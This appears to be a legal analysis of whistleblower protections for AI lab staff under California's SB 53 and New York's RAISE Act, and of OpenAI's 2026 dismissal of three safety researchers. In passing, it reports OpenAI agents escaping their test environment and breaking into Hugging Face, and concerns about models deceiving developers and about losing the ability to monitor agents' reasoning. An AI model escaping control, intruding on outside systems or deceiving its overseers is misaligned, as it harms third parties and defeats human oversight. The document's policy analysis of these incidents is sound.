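Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who discloses that the company's activities "pose" a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model "will materially contribute to" death, injury or damage. Neither phrase requires that anyone has yet been hurt. The clause also protects reports that the company has violated its transparency duties. Many such violations injure nobody, such as failing to publish a framework or making a misleading claim about testing.

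The Public Press appears to have mistaken the four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm, for the list of things employees may report. Section 1107.1 does not use the term "critical safety incident", and the definition of a covered employee refers only to the *risk* of such incidents. Luskin makes a similar mistake by treating the incidents as events that must happen before a concern is worth reporting. Her list also omits the fourth kind, deception by a model, which requires no injury and is included in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

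The California Legislature described the bill in its analysis as protecting employees who report "certain risks or noncompliance", so Wiener's hesitant answer to the Public Press was correct.

Harm matters when the suspected violation is a failure to report an incident, because most incidents are not reportable until somebody has been injured. An employee who wanted to report a theft of model weights that had hurt nobody would have to show that the company had broken its framework's security provisions or that the theft created a catastrophic risk.

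Under the definitions, an employee whose job is to prevent a loss of control that could foreseeably kill one person is a covered employee. But if the same employee warns the Attorney General that a lawful project could kill one person, or ten, the clause offers no protection, because the danger falls below the catastrophic threshold. The critics were right that the clause leaves many early warnings unprotected, but this is because the dangers are too small to qualify.

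### Where a report can go

Luskin questioned whether "the Attorney General" meant California's or the United States'. It means California's, because the act requires the Attorney General to report each year to the state Legislature and the governor on disclosures by covered employees, a duty that makes sense only for the state official. The US Attorney General also qualifies, as "a federal authority".

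The act does not define "federal authority," and Luskin and the Institute doubted whether the term includes members of Congress. If a current employee gave testimony like William Saunders' to a Senate subcommittee, Section 1102.5 should protect disclosures of legal violations, since it covers testimony before a public body holding a hearing. To be protected for disclosing dangers that break no law, the employee would have to persuade a court that a congressional committee is a federal authority.

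The Office of Emergency Services is also missing from the new clause's list, although it receives the companies' own risk summaries. Employees can report violations to it under the general law, but a covered employee who warned it about a danger that broke no law would have no clear protection. Neither section protects a disclosure to the press, even when people are in imminent danger.

Covered employees can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The Attorney General refers calls to the appropriate government authority, according to *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office that employers can display at work. The Attorney General can also pass employee reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies after weighing risks to trade secrets and security.

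The first yearly summary of employee reports is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary must protect employees' confidentiality. The act contains no similar guarantee for reports the Attorney General forwards, so Luskin called for explicit confidentiality rules.

The Institute doubts that officials could do much with a warning. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when no one has broken a law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Even if a covered employee persuaded the state that a lawful project was dangerous, the state might not be able to stop it.

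Officials also need the expertise to understand what whistleblowers report. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, a lead author of the expert report that Newsom commissioned, told CalMatters (2025) that the act's practical effect would depend on how the state implements and enforces it. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, by Abra Ganz and Karl Koch, cites a survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The survey is weak evidence about lab employees in general, because the article does not give the number of respondents and Koch founded the group that ran it, the AI Whistleblower Initiative. The article also reports that the Attorney General's office had announced plans to hire an AI expert.

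Ganz and Koch hoped that the Office of Emergency Services would prescribe what companies must put in their risk assessments, so that employees would carry less of the burden of warning the state. The statute gives little support for this hope, because it requires the Office to set up a way for companies to submit summaries but leaves the assessment method to each company's framework.

### The anonymous internal channel

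Every large frontier developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report catastrophic dangers or violations of the transparency duties. As under SB 1047, the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports each quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in them. This provides the anonymous route to the board that *A Right to Warn* requested, but the company does not have to open the process to former staff or send reports to anyone outside the company.

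The act does not define "reasonable". The Institute warns that employees may not trust a channel run by company lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or by an executive whom a report might accuse. It also thinks companies will often be able to work out who made an anonymous report, especially if only a small group can use the channel. The clause does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify the employee.

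An employee who loses anonymity could be left without protection from retaliation, because the channel and the ban on retaliation use different tests. An employee may use the channel on a "good faith" belief, meaning an honest one, but the ban protects only reports made with "reasonable cause", which also requires adequate grounds. For example, a safety researcher might honestly believe, because of a colleague's remark, that a new model can help design a pathogen. The researcher could report that concern through the channel. But if the company identified and dismissed the researcher, a court might find that the remark did not provide reasonable cause, and the researcher would then lose a claim under section 1107.1.

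Even a well-founded report might be unprotected because of who receives it. The ban on retaliation covers reports to a superior or to another covered employee with authority to investigate, and a lawyer or outside contractor who receives reports through the company's channel may be neither. A court that construed the act liberally would probably protect reports made through the channel, but the drafters could have removed the doubt by adding it to the list of protected routes.

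Section 98.6 of the Labor Code might help the researcher. It protects employees who exercise any right the Labor Code gives them, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. Using the anonymous channel is arguably such a right.

### Suing over retaliation

Section 1107.1 keeps the shifted burden of proof from the March draft. If a company dismisses a safety engineer three weeks after the engineer reports to the Attorney General and cites poor performance, the engineer must first show that the report more likely than not played a part. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that the performance problems alone would have led to the dismissal. The Institute notes that employees who rely on the general law get a similar shift.

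A court can order temporary relief, such as returning an employee to work, if there is reasonable cause to believe the company violated the clause. The order stays in force while the company appeals, although the company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. Temporary relief could matter more to a safety researcher than damages awarded years later, since a model may be on the market long before a trial.

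The clause is less clear about compensation. It provides for legal fees, but Luskin complained that it does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* advised employers that covered employees could claim damages for any harm they suffered. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) described only a civil action for an injunction, in addition to remedies under existing law.

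Section 1107.1 preserves all other remedies, so the new clause's thresholds may matter less in practice. Luskin noted that California's courts already allow employees to sue when a dismissal violates public policy, without meeting those thresholds. She also noted that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, so a company may be able to move a claim for damages from court to a private hearing.

SB 53 sets much larger penalties for breaches of its transparency duties than California law sets for retaliation. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each breach by a large developer, including a failure to follow its own framework. Retaliation under section 1102.5 carries a penalty of at most $10,000 per employee for each violation. A company at the revenue threshold of $500 million a year earns that amount in less than eleven minutes. The Institute concluded that such a fine would not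 deter a large developer, although a lawsuit might. If an employee lost equity worth millions, a successful claim for it would cost the company far more than the penalty.

Section 1102.5's $10,000 penalty may not apply to retaliation for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The section imposes the penalty for violations "of this section", and dismissing a covered employee for such a report violates section 1107.1 instead. Section 98.6 could again apply, and it carries a penalty of the same size. It also treats punishment within 90 days of protected activity as unlawful unless the employer shows otherwise.

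Employees normally have a year to complain to the Labor Commissioner about retaliation. The Department's list of retaliation laws that the Commissioner enforces has no entry for section 1107.1 between sections 1102.5 and 1137, although the list already reflects other changes from January 2026. But the new clause refers to administrative proceedings and citations, which suggests legislators expected the Commissioner to have a role. A covered employee would be safer citing section 98.6 as well.

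### Three cases

If a product engineer at a large developer learns that the company has released a model without a dangerous-capability test that its published framework requires, section 1102.5 protects the engineer in reporting this to the Attorney General, another government agency or a manager. State law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so skipping the test is a violation of state law. The engineer does not need to be a covered employee or to show that the release could hurt anyone. This settles Jacob Hilton's 2024 hypothetical case in the employees' favour, provided that the company's framework contains the promise it broke.

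The answer is less certain if the test appears only in an internal manual. The engineer could argue that the manual is part of the framework, which the act defines as the company's "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks. If that failed, the engineer would need another violation, such as a misleading public claim that the company tests every model before release. Such a claim would also be the main violation to allege at a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million, which need not adopt a framework but must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The company could defend the claim as reasonable and made in good faith. If there were no violation, only a covered employee could report the release, and only as a catastrophic risk.

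If an independent red-team contractor, hired to attack a model before release, finds that it gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon and the company ignores the finding, neither section protects the contractor for taking it to the Attorney General. The definition of covered employee requires "an employee", and section 1102.5 has the same limit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the final amendments, so a court could not easily treat the omission as an accident. Ganz and Koch add that companies can use non-disclosure agreements to stop outside evaluators from taking their concerns to a regulator, or even to the company's own board.

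The Institute thinks a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. Greenberg Traurig warned employers that California defines "employee" and joint employment broadly, and advised AI developers to check their contractors' practices. Section 1102.5 also counts some client companies as employers, so a staffing agency employee sent to work at an AI lab could be protected for reporting a violation of law. Protection for reporting a weapons risk that broke no law would remain doubtful.

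The answer would be different for a red-teamer on the company's own staff, whose job is to assess the risk. The definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a biological weapon, so the company's best defence would be that the model only repeated information available elsewhere. An outside specialist could therefore tell a covered employee, who could report the danger to the Attorney General with protection. But the specialist would have to find a willing employee, and telling them might still breach the specialist's contract if it limits whom they can tell.

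SB 53 does not forbid a company from making a departing employee choose between signing a non-disparagement agreement and losing vested equity, as long as the agreement leaves the employee free to make protected reports. The clause covers an agreement that "prevents a covered employee from disclosing" information to a list of recipients that does not include journalists or the public. An agreement that forbade criticism to anyone, including officials, would be unlawful as far as it blocked those reports. Any employee who saw such an agreement could report it to the authorities, because section 1102.5 also protects reports of violations of the whistleblower clause. The company could fix the agreement by exempting reports to the listed recipients, and SB 53 would then allow the promise not to criticise it in public.

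The same limit applies to the threat to equity. Section 1107.1 bans retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" protected information, and refusing to sign a contract is not a disclosure. Cancelling the equity because the employee had already gone to the Attorney General would be retaliation. The Public Press was therefore right that the act does not specifically address equity clawbacks.

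The ban on contracts protects only covered employees, so others are in a weaker position. Section 1102.5 forbids rules, regulations and policies that block reports of violations, and standard paperwork that every departing employee must sign looks very much like a policy. Section 232.5 stops employers from requiring employees to waive the right to disclose working conditions, but the danger a model poses to the public is not a working condition.

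The definition of covered employee does not mention former staff either, so a company that tried to enforce an exit agreement a year later might argue that the signer no longer qualified. The ban on entering into such a contract should still apply if the person signed while employed, but no court has decided this. If the clause had been in force when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he could have reported a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General while still employed there, but it would not have entitled him to keep his equity and criticise the company in a newspaper.

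## How New York's RAISE Act lost its employee protections

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 5 March 2025, about a week after Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 as a whistleblower bill. Bores's bill combined employee protections with safety duties for companies, which SB 53 did not yet include. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* described the New York bill as inspired by SB 1047. Andrew Gounardes filed the same text in the State Senate on 27 March.

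According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores wrote in a memo summarizing the bill that AI labs needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Legislators had dropped the third-party review and the ban on firing those employees before they passed the bill that June.

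### What section 1422 would have protected

The employee protections were in section 1422 of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). They applied to "large developers", which the bill defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model using more than $5 million of computing power and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models.

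Like SB 1047, section 1422 covered employees in any job and corporate officers, as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. It bound the developer's contractors as well as the developer, so a testing firm hired by an AI company could not have dismissed one of its own staff for reporting on that company.

Employees could report the developer's activities if they had reasonable cause to believe that these posed "an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that acted with limited human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

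The protection applied "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law", which former OpenAI employees had been asking for since June 2024. But section 1422 did not separately protect reports that a company had violated the RAISE Act, whereas the Californian bills protected reports of violations of their own requirements. An employee who reported that the company had never published its safety protocol would have needed protection from another statute, unless the omission also created a risk of critical harm.

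An employee could report to the company or directly to the state Attorney General. The section also protected employees who only threatened to report. It forbade companies to "prevent" a report as well as to punish one, and that wording was broad enough to cover a confidentiality agreement used to block a warning to the Attorney General. A separate provision voided any contract term meant to waive or obstruct liability under the act, which might have helped a departing employee who had signed away a retaliation claim.

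The section offered limited remedies. An employee could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, and the Attorney General could sue for a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, payable to the employee. The section did not mention lost wages, damages or legal fees, and it did not require companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described these protections in May and noted that the bill never used the word "whistleblower". The article also reported the National Whistleblower Center's call for a federal law, since the bill would protect only the staff of certain developers in one state.

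### When the section disappeared

Legislators removed section 1422 in an amendment before the one Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. New York publishes a new print of a bill each time legislators amend it, and the prints confirm the earlier removal, which MultiState also reports. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) mistakenly attributes the removal to the March amendment.

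The first amended print, dated 3 June 2025, kept section 1422 and expanded the duty to inform staff of their rights, so that companies would have had to tell new employees when they started work as well as post a notice. The second amended print, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dated 9 June, has no employee section. Its section 1422 deals with violations, and the penalty for retaliation and the rule on void contract terms are gone. The word "employee" appears only in a provision that lets companies redact published documents to protect employees' privacy.

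Both chambers passed the 9 June text on 12 June, the Senate by 58 votes to 1, according to *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* on the legislative tracker PRIA. Hochul signed it in December. The 2026 amendment confirms that the 9 June text became law, because it repeals the article "as proposed in legislative bills numbers S. 6953-B and A. 6453-B", the numbers of the 9 June prints.

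Cooley appears to have compared the 2026 law with the 3 June print, the only version that contains everything Cooley describes as part of the "original" act. Its description includes the annual audit and the $5 million spending test for large developers, which legislators had deleted by 9 June, and fines of $10 million and $30 million, which were not in the March text.

The table follows the main provisions through each version.

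| Provision | March 2025 | 3 June 2025 | 9 June 2025 (signed in December) | Amendment signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee protections | Section 1422 | Section 1422, with notice to new staff | None | None |
| Annual independent audit | Required | Required | None | None |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
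| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 5% of the cost of computing power used in training | $10 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for later violations | 15% of that cost | $30 million | $30 million | $3 million |

The legislature itself removed the employee protections from the RAISE Act, six months before the governor's demands became public. The same amended version of the bill also dropped the audit requirement. That autumn, California's Assembly cut the audit requirement from its own bill and narrowed the whistleblower protections.

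### Whether state labor law already covered it

Bores explained the change to MultiState, saying his office believed that "most (if not all) of the conduct" in the whistleblower section was "already covered in the New York Labor Law". The relevant provision is section 740, New York's general whistleblower law for employees (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). It matches or exceeds section 1422 on most points but leaves several gaps.

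Section 740 protects anyone who works for pay under an employer's direction, whatever their job. It also covers former employees, whom section 1422 did not mention, and individual independent contractors who are not themselves employers. It therefore protects a red-teamer whom an AI company hires directly, but not unpaid advisers or contractors that are companies.

Another gap affects the staff of outside testing firms, because section 740 protects reports about an activity, policy or practice "of the employer". If an AI company paid a firm to test a model and one of the firm's employees warned the state about the results, the firm could argue that section 740 does not apply because the danger came from the AI company. Section 1422 would have protected that employee.

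Under section 740, employees may report any violation of law and any activity they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The section sets no minimum number of deaths, so an employee can warn that a lawful product might kill ten people. Section 1422 would have required a risk to at least 100 people.

The general law protects warnings of purely financial harm, and of a small chance of an enormous disaster, less securely than section 1422 did. A model that stole $1 billion without human direction would have met section 1422's test for critical harm, but might not endanger public health or safety. An employee could reasonably call a 1 per cent chance of an engineered pandemic an "unreasonable" risk, which was enough for section 1422, but a company could reply that so small a chance is not a "substantial and specific" danger.

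Section 740 allows reports to a supervisor or to any "public body", which includes Congress, state legislatures, their individual members and staff, courts, law enforcement, and federal, state and local agencies. Section 1422 allowed reports only to the company and the Attorney General. Neither section covers reports to the press.

But section 740 imposes a condition that section 1422 did not. Before reporting to a public body, an employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. There are five exceptions, three of which are likely to matter in AI companies:

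- the danger to the public is imminent and serious;
- the employee reasonably believes that the employer would destroy evidence or conceal the problem;
- the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

*A Right to Warn* had also accepted that staff should try an internal channel first, but only if it was anonymous. Section 740 does not require employers to provide an anonymous channel, so an employee who follows the rule may have to reveal their identity to the company before contacting the state. The rule does not apply to people who give evidence to a public body holding an inquiry, as William Saunders did in the US Senate.

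Section 740 gives employees much stronger remedies than section 1422 would have. An employee has two years to sue and can have the case heard by a jury. The court can order the employer to reinstate the employee or pay compensation instead, and to pay lost wages, benefits and "other remuneration", which might include equity. It can also award legal fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. But the employee has to bring the case, whereas under section 1422 the Attorney General could have sued for the penalty. A court can also make the employee pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact.

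Section 740 bans "retaliatory action", which means dismissing, threatening, penalising or otherwise discriminating against people who use their rights under the section. Unlike section 1422, it does not ban companies from preventing a report. A company that requires a departing engineer to promise silence has not obviously retaliated, because the engineer has not yet reported anything. If the engineer went to the authorities anyway and the company cancelled their equity in response, section 740 would probably apply, since it protects former employees from penalties. But the agreement might discourage the engineer from reporting at all. The deletion mattered most to the former employees on this point, because OpenAI's exit agreements had started their campaign.

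From 3 June the RAISE Act applied to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". An employee in San Francisco could have argued that section 1422 covered them because their company's model operated in New York. Section 740 has no similar wording, and an employee living and working in California, where most major AI developers are based, would probably have to rely on California law.

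Bores was therefore largely right about the conduct that employees can report. The main gaps in the labor law concern silencing agreements, the staff of outside firms, and the duty to tell the employer first. Legislators could have closed them with a short section that added to that law instead of duplicating it.

Lawyers' summaries of the amended act can give employees the wrong impression that they are unprotected. Davis Polk (2026), for example, lists "the absence of whistleblower protections" among the act's main differences from California's law. That is true of the RAISE Act itself, but section 740 applies to AI companies as it does to other private employers.

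For people who work in New York, the state's general whistleblower law is wider than California's clause because it covers individual contractors and protects warnings about dangers below the catastrophic threshold. In New York, a red-team contractor with evidence that a model can help make a biological weapon could take it to the Attorney General after telling a supervisor, or immediately if an exception applied. The same contractor has no clear protection in California. However, California's law bans contracts that silence covered employees and lets them go to the Attorney General without first warning the company.

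### The governor's rewriting and the lobbying

The bill that passed in June still contained much that companies disliked. A large developer had to publish a safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The test was objective, so a company could not meet it merely by concluding that its own model was safe.

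The legislature sent the bill to Hochul on 9 December. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, she returned a copy that week in which she had crossed out the original text and substituted wording almost identical to SB 53's. Someone familiar with the negotiations told Axios that the new version dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the requirement for detailed safety standards and a duty to report security incidents. MultiState wrote that Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace it.

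Axios reported that AI companies and start-ups, which it did not name, had been asking for major changes and had suggested that the bill follow SB 53 more closely. In the same week, Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), began advertising against Bores, who was standing for Congress in Manhattan. It claimed that the RAISE Act would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs". President Trump was also preparing an executive order to challenge state AI laws, and he issued it about a week before Hochul signed the bill.

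Hochul's draft gave the companies the model they had asked for, but published accounts do not show whether lobbying, the threat of federal action or her own views mattered most. Her spokesperson told Axios that New York was "leading with common-sense laws" in the absence of federal leadership. Section 1422 had already been removed in June. No account links its removal to the companies or Leading the Future, and the only explanation on record is Bores's.

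Copying SB 53 in full would have restored some employee protections, because SB 53 has a whistleblower clause. The text that Bores and Hochul agreed on has none. New York thus adopted most of California's transparency rules but relied on section 740 to protect employees, the people best placed to report violations.

Hochul signed the June text on 19 December in return for a chapter amendment, a second law containing the agreed changes. That day, the act's supporters said in a press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), that it "sets a new floor for AI safety", although they had already agreed to replace most of it. Bores introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 as New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amendment replaced the whole article with a new one, which takes effect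 on 1 January 2027.

### What the amended act requires

The amended act takes most of its duties from SB 53, along with the $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier ones. It does not restore the independent audit. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and disclose how much they were involved with each model, but it can decide how much outside scrutiny to accept.

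The amended act no longer bans releasing unreasonably risky models. It instead requires a company to assess the risk under its own framework and publish a summary. An engineer who thought a release unreasonably dangerous could have reported it as a breach of the act under the June text. Under the amended text, the engineer would have to show that the company had broken its framework or another duty, or else report a substantial and specific danger to the public. Section 740 protects both kinds of report, so the change weakens the state's power to stop a release more than it weakens protection for employees who warn about one.

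The amended act kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, but the deadline now applies to fewer events. Like SB 1047, the June text covered a broad list of events, including theft of a model's weights and failures of controls, if they gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended text uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident, most of which require actual harm.

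The June text might have required a company to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, but the amended text does not. The same is probably true of a break-out like the one that reached Hugging Face in 2026, unless it met the definition's test for deception by a model.

Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Members of the public will also be able to report critical safety incidents to the office, although it may decide not to review their reports. Employees could report this way too, and section 740 would protect them if they met its conditions, because the office is a public body. The office can make rules to implement the act, a power that California's law does not give its own agency.

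The maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The March bill would have allowed even higher penalties for the biggest companies. Under that bill, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power to train frontier models would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation and up to $150 million for each later one. The Attorney General can seek the new penalties only from large frontier developers. Smaller developers also have legal duties, and their staff can report breaches under section 740, but the act sets no civil penalty for those breaches.

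The amended act also requires large frontier developers to file a statement with the office every two years identifying their owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the office's costs. California has no equivalent requirements. A company that fails to file or pay in New York faces penalties of $1,000 a day, according to Davis Polk.

In the New York State Senate's copy of the amendment, a section headed "Loss of equity" says that a fall in the value of equity does not count towards the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk, the same rule as in California. The heading could mislead anyone who has followed the dispute over OpenAI's exit terms, because the section does not concern companies taking back employees' shares. If a model's cyberattack caused $200 million of direct damage and wiped $5 billion off the victim's market value, only the $200 million would count, and the incident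 would fall below the threshold.

### Former lab employees and the New York bill

Former employees most clearly influenced the RAISE Act through SB 1047. Saunders and Kokotajlo had publicly defended that bill's protection for employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken, and section 1422 of the RAISE Act contained the same protection in similar words. The similarity does not show that they or any other former lab employee helped write the New York version.

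The printed versions of the bill credit only legislators. Axios and MultiState attribute the decisions about the text to Bores and Hochul, and Whistleblower Network News cites the National Whistleblower Center as the advocate for stronger protection. None of the three mentions a letter, testimony or article by a former lab employee addressed to the New York legislature or governor. They focus on the bill's contents and the negotiations and do not list its supporters, so the omission is weak evidence that former employees took no part.

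They also had little time to defend section 1422. Legislators removed it on 9 June and passed the bill three days later. When Hochul's changes drew national attention in December, the bill had lacked employee protections for six months.

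## The OpenAI dismissals of 2026 and efforts to widen the protections

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers and accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. SB 53's whistleblower clause had been in force for nine months. Its list of people to whom covered employees may take their concerns does not include independent experts, although *A Right to Warn* had asked for that route in 2024.

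### What OpenAI and the researchers allege

OpenAI did not at first identify the researchers, the organisation or the information, according to Common Dreams' summary of the Journal's report. A spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". One of the Journal's reporters then named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they had worked on teams focused on AI safety and on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

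On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers, to preserve people's ability to monitor what AI models are doing, and to let its safety staff talk openly with external ones. They did not believe their dealings with outsiders had ever gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. They also feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals would discourage former colleagues from speaking freely.

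Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the testing organisation that OpenAI had allowed to examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. In an account reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out of the building. He said the only reason anyone gave him, and only orally, was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed OpenAI had actually dismissed him because he had warned for several months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. He considered such monitoring one of the best ways to catch misbehaviour.

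Balesni had worked on a commitment among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning understandable to people. He said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quoted the letter's statement that Balesni had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". He therefore did share some material, and the dispute in his case is over whether what remained was confidential.

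Wang's case looks different because her account doesn't involve disclosing anything outside the company. She said that an error by OpenAI's IT staff had left an executive's email available to her, and that she opened it accidentally and reported this within minutes.

According to *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. He was then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that OpenAI had also allowed to examine records of the attack. The setting might explain why a company worried about leaks lost trust in its staff, but it does not show that anyone leaked anything. It may also prevent either side from proving what the chats contained.

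OpenAI's research leaders answered the letter on 9 October. In a note that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising them. They agreed with the researchers about monitoring and promised to go ahead with outside assessors. They declined to describe the breach because the company generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders cannot test the central allegation. The researchers' accounts are also one-sided, and Korbak's view of the company's motive is an inference.

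Three days later, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) made the case against OpenAI in Fortune, in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. They said they had worked inside a frontier AI lab and were helping AI whistleblowers. They pointed out that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a voluntary White House accord whose four commitments included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. They argued that a company that polices itself shares only what it wants to. They noted that OpenAI had disclosed the July attack only after Hugging Face announced it, and had kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it.

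The record of late disclosure is good evidence for rules that do not depend on a company's goodwill. It is weaker evidence about the dismissals, since a company can give an evaluator an authorised channel and still object to private chats with its staff. But if Korbak's account is accurate, nobody told him which conversation was not allowed, and his former colleagues cannot know which ones to avoid.

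Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had said on the day of the Journal's report that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions, asking for answers by 13 November, though a letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel a reply. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted a promise that it would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and they wanted its pause on its most capable models to last until independent oversight was in place.

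The lawmakers also wrote, citing the New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned this in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

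### Applying California's clause to the dismissals

The three could base a claim on what they told outside organisations, which is the conduct OpenAI objects to, or on what they told their own managers, which Korbak believes was the real reason for the dismissals. The two claims would have very different chances of success.

Either would require employment under Californian law because, according to the Institute for Law & AI, the Labor Code governs only employment contracts under that law. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, but the press accounts do not establish where each of the three worked or which law governed their contracts.

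Korbak and Balesni have strong arguments that they were covered employees, because the critical safety incidents that define the group include a model deceiving its developer. Korbak was the contact for an investigation into agents that had escaped their test environment, and Balesni's work was meant to keep such deception detectable. OpenAI could reply that acting as a liaison or negotiating does not make someone responsible for the risk itself, though the legislature's instruction to interpret the act liberally favours the researchers. Less is known about Wang's duties. If OpenAI chose to send yearly notices to covered employees, its records should show whom it counted as covered.

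The published facts do not establish what information the three disclosed. Details of the Hugging Face attack might well have given them reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had broken a law, though not necessarily SB 53. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack under other state laws. The suit has not yet proved a violation, but it makes it easier to argue that an informed employee could reasonably have suspected one in September.

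A warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents is harder to classify. If OpenAI's published safety framework promised that monitoring, or if the company misled the public about it, the warning would concern a violation of SB 53. Otherwise, it would have to describe a catastrophic risk to qualify. The act lists escape from a developer's control as a cause of such risk, but Korbak would need reasonable grounds to expect harm above the act's threshold. Evidence about a particular model would help him more than concern about a trend. Turner, Scorah and Koch say OpenAI's documentation describes GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, as harder to monitor.

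The claim based on outside conversations fails because METR and Redwood are private organisations, and neither the clause nor section 1102.5 lists such bodies as recipients. To accept the claim, even a court that read the act generously would have to add a recipient that the Legislature left out. The claim would also fail under New York's section 740, because a private nonprofit is not a "public body".

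OpenAI had authorised some contact with METR and Redwood. This might help a researcher show that the company's stated reason for dismissal was a pretext, since an employee who did what the job required has not obviously mishandled anything. It does not make those conversations whistleblowing. Whether it would help show pretext depends on the scope of the authorisation, which OpenAI has not published.

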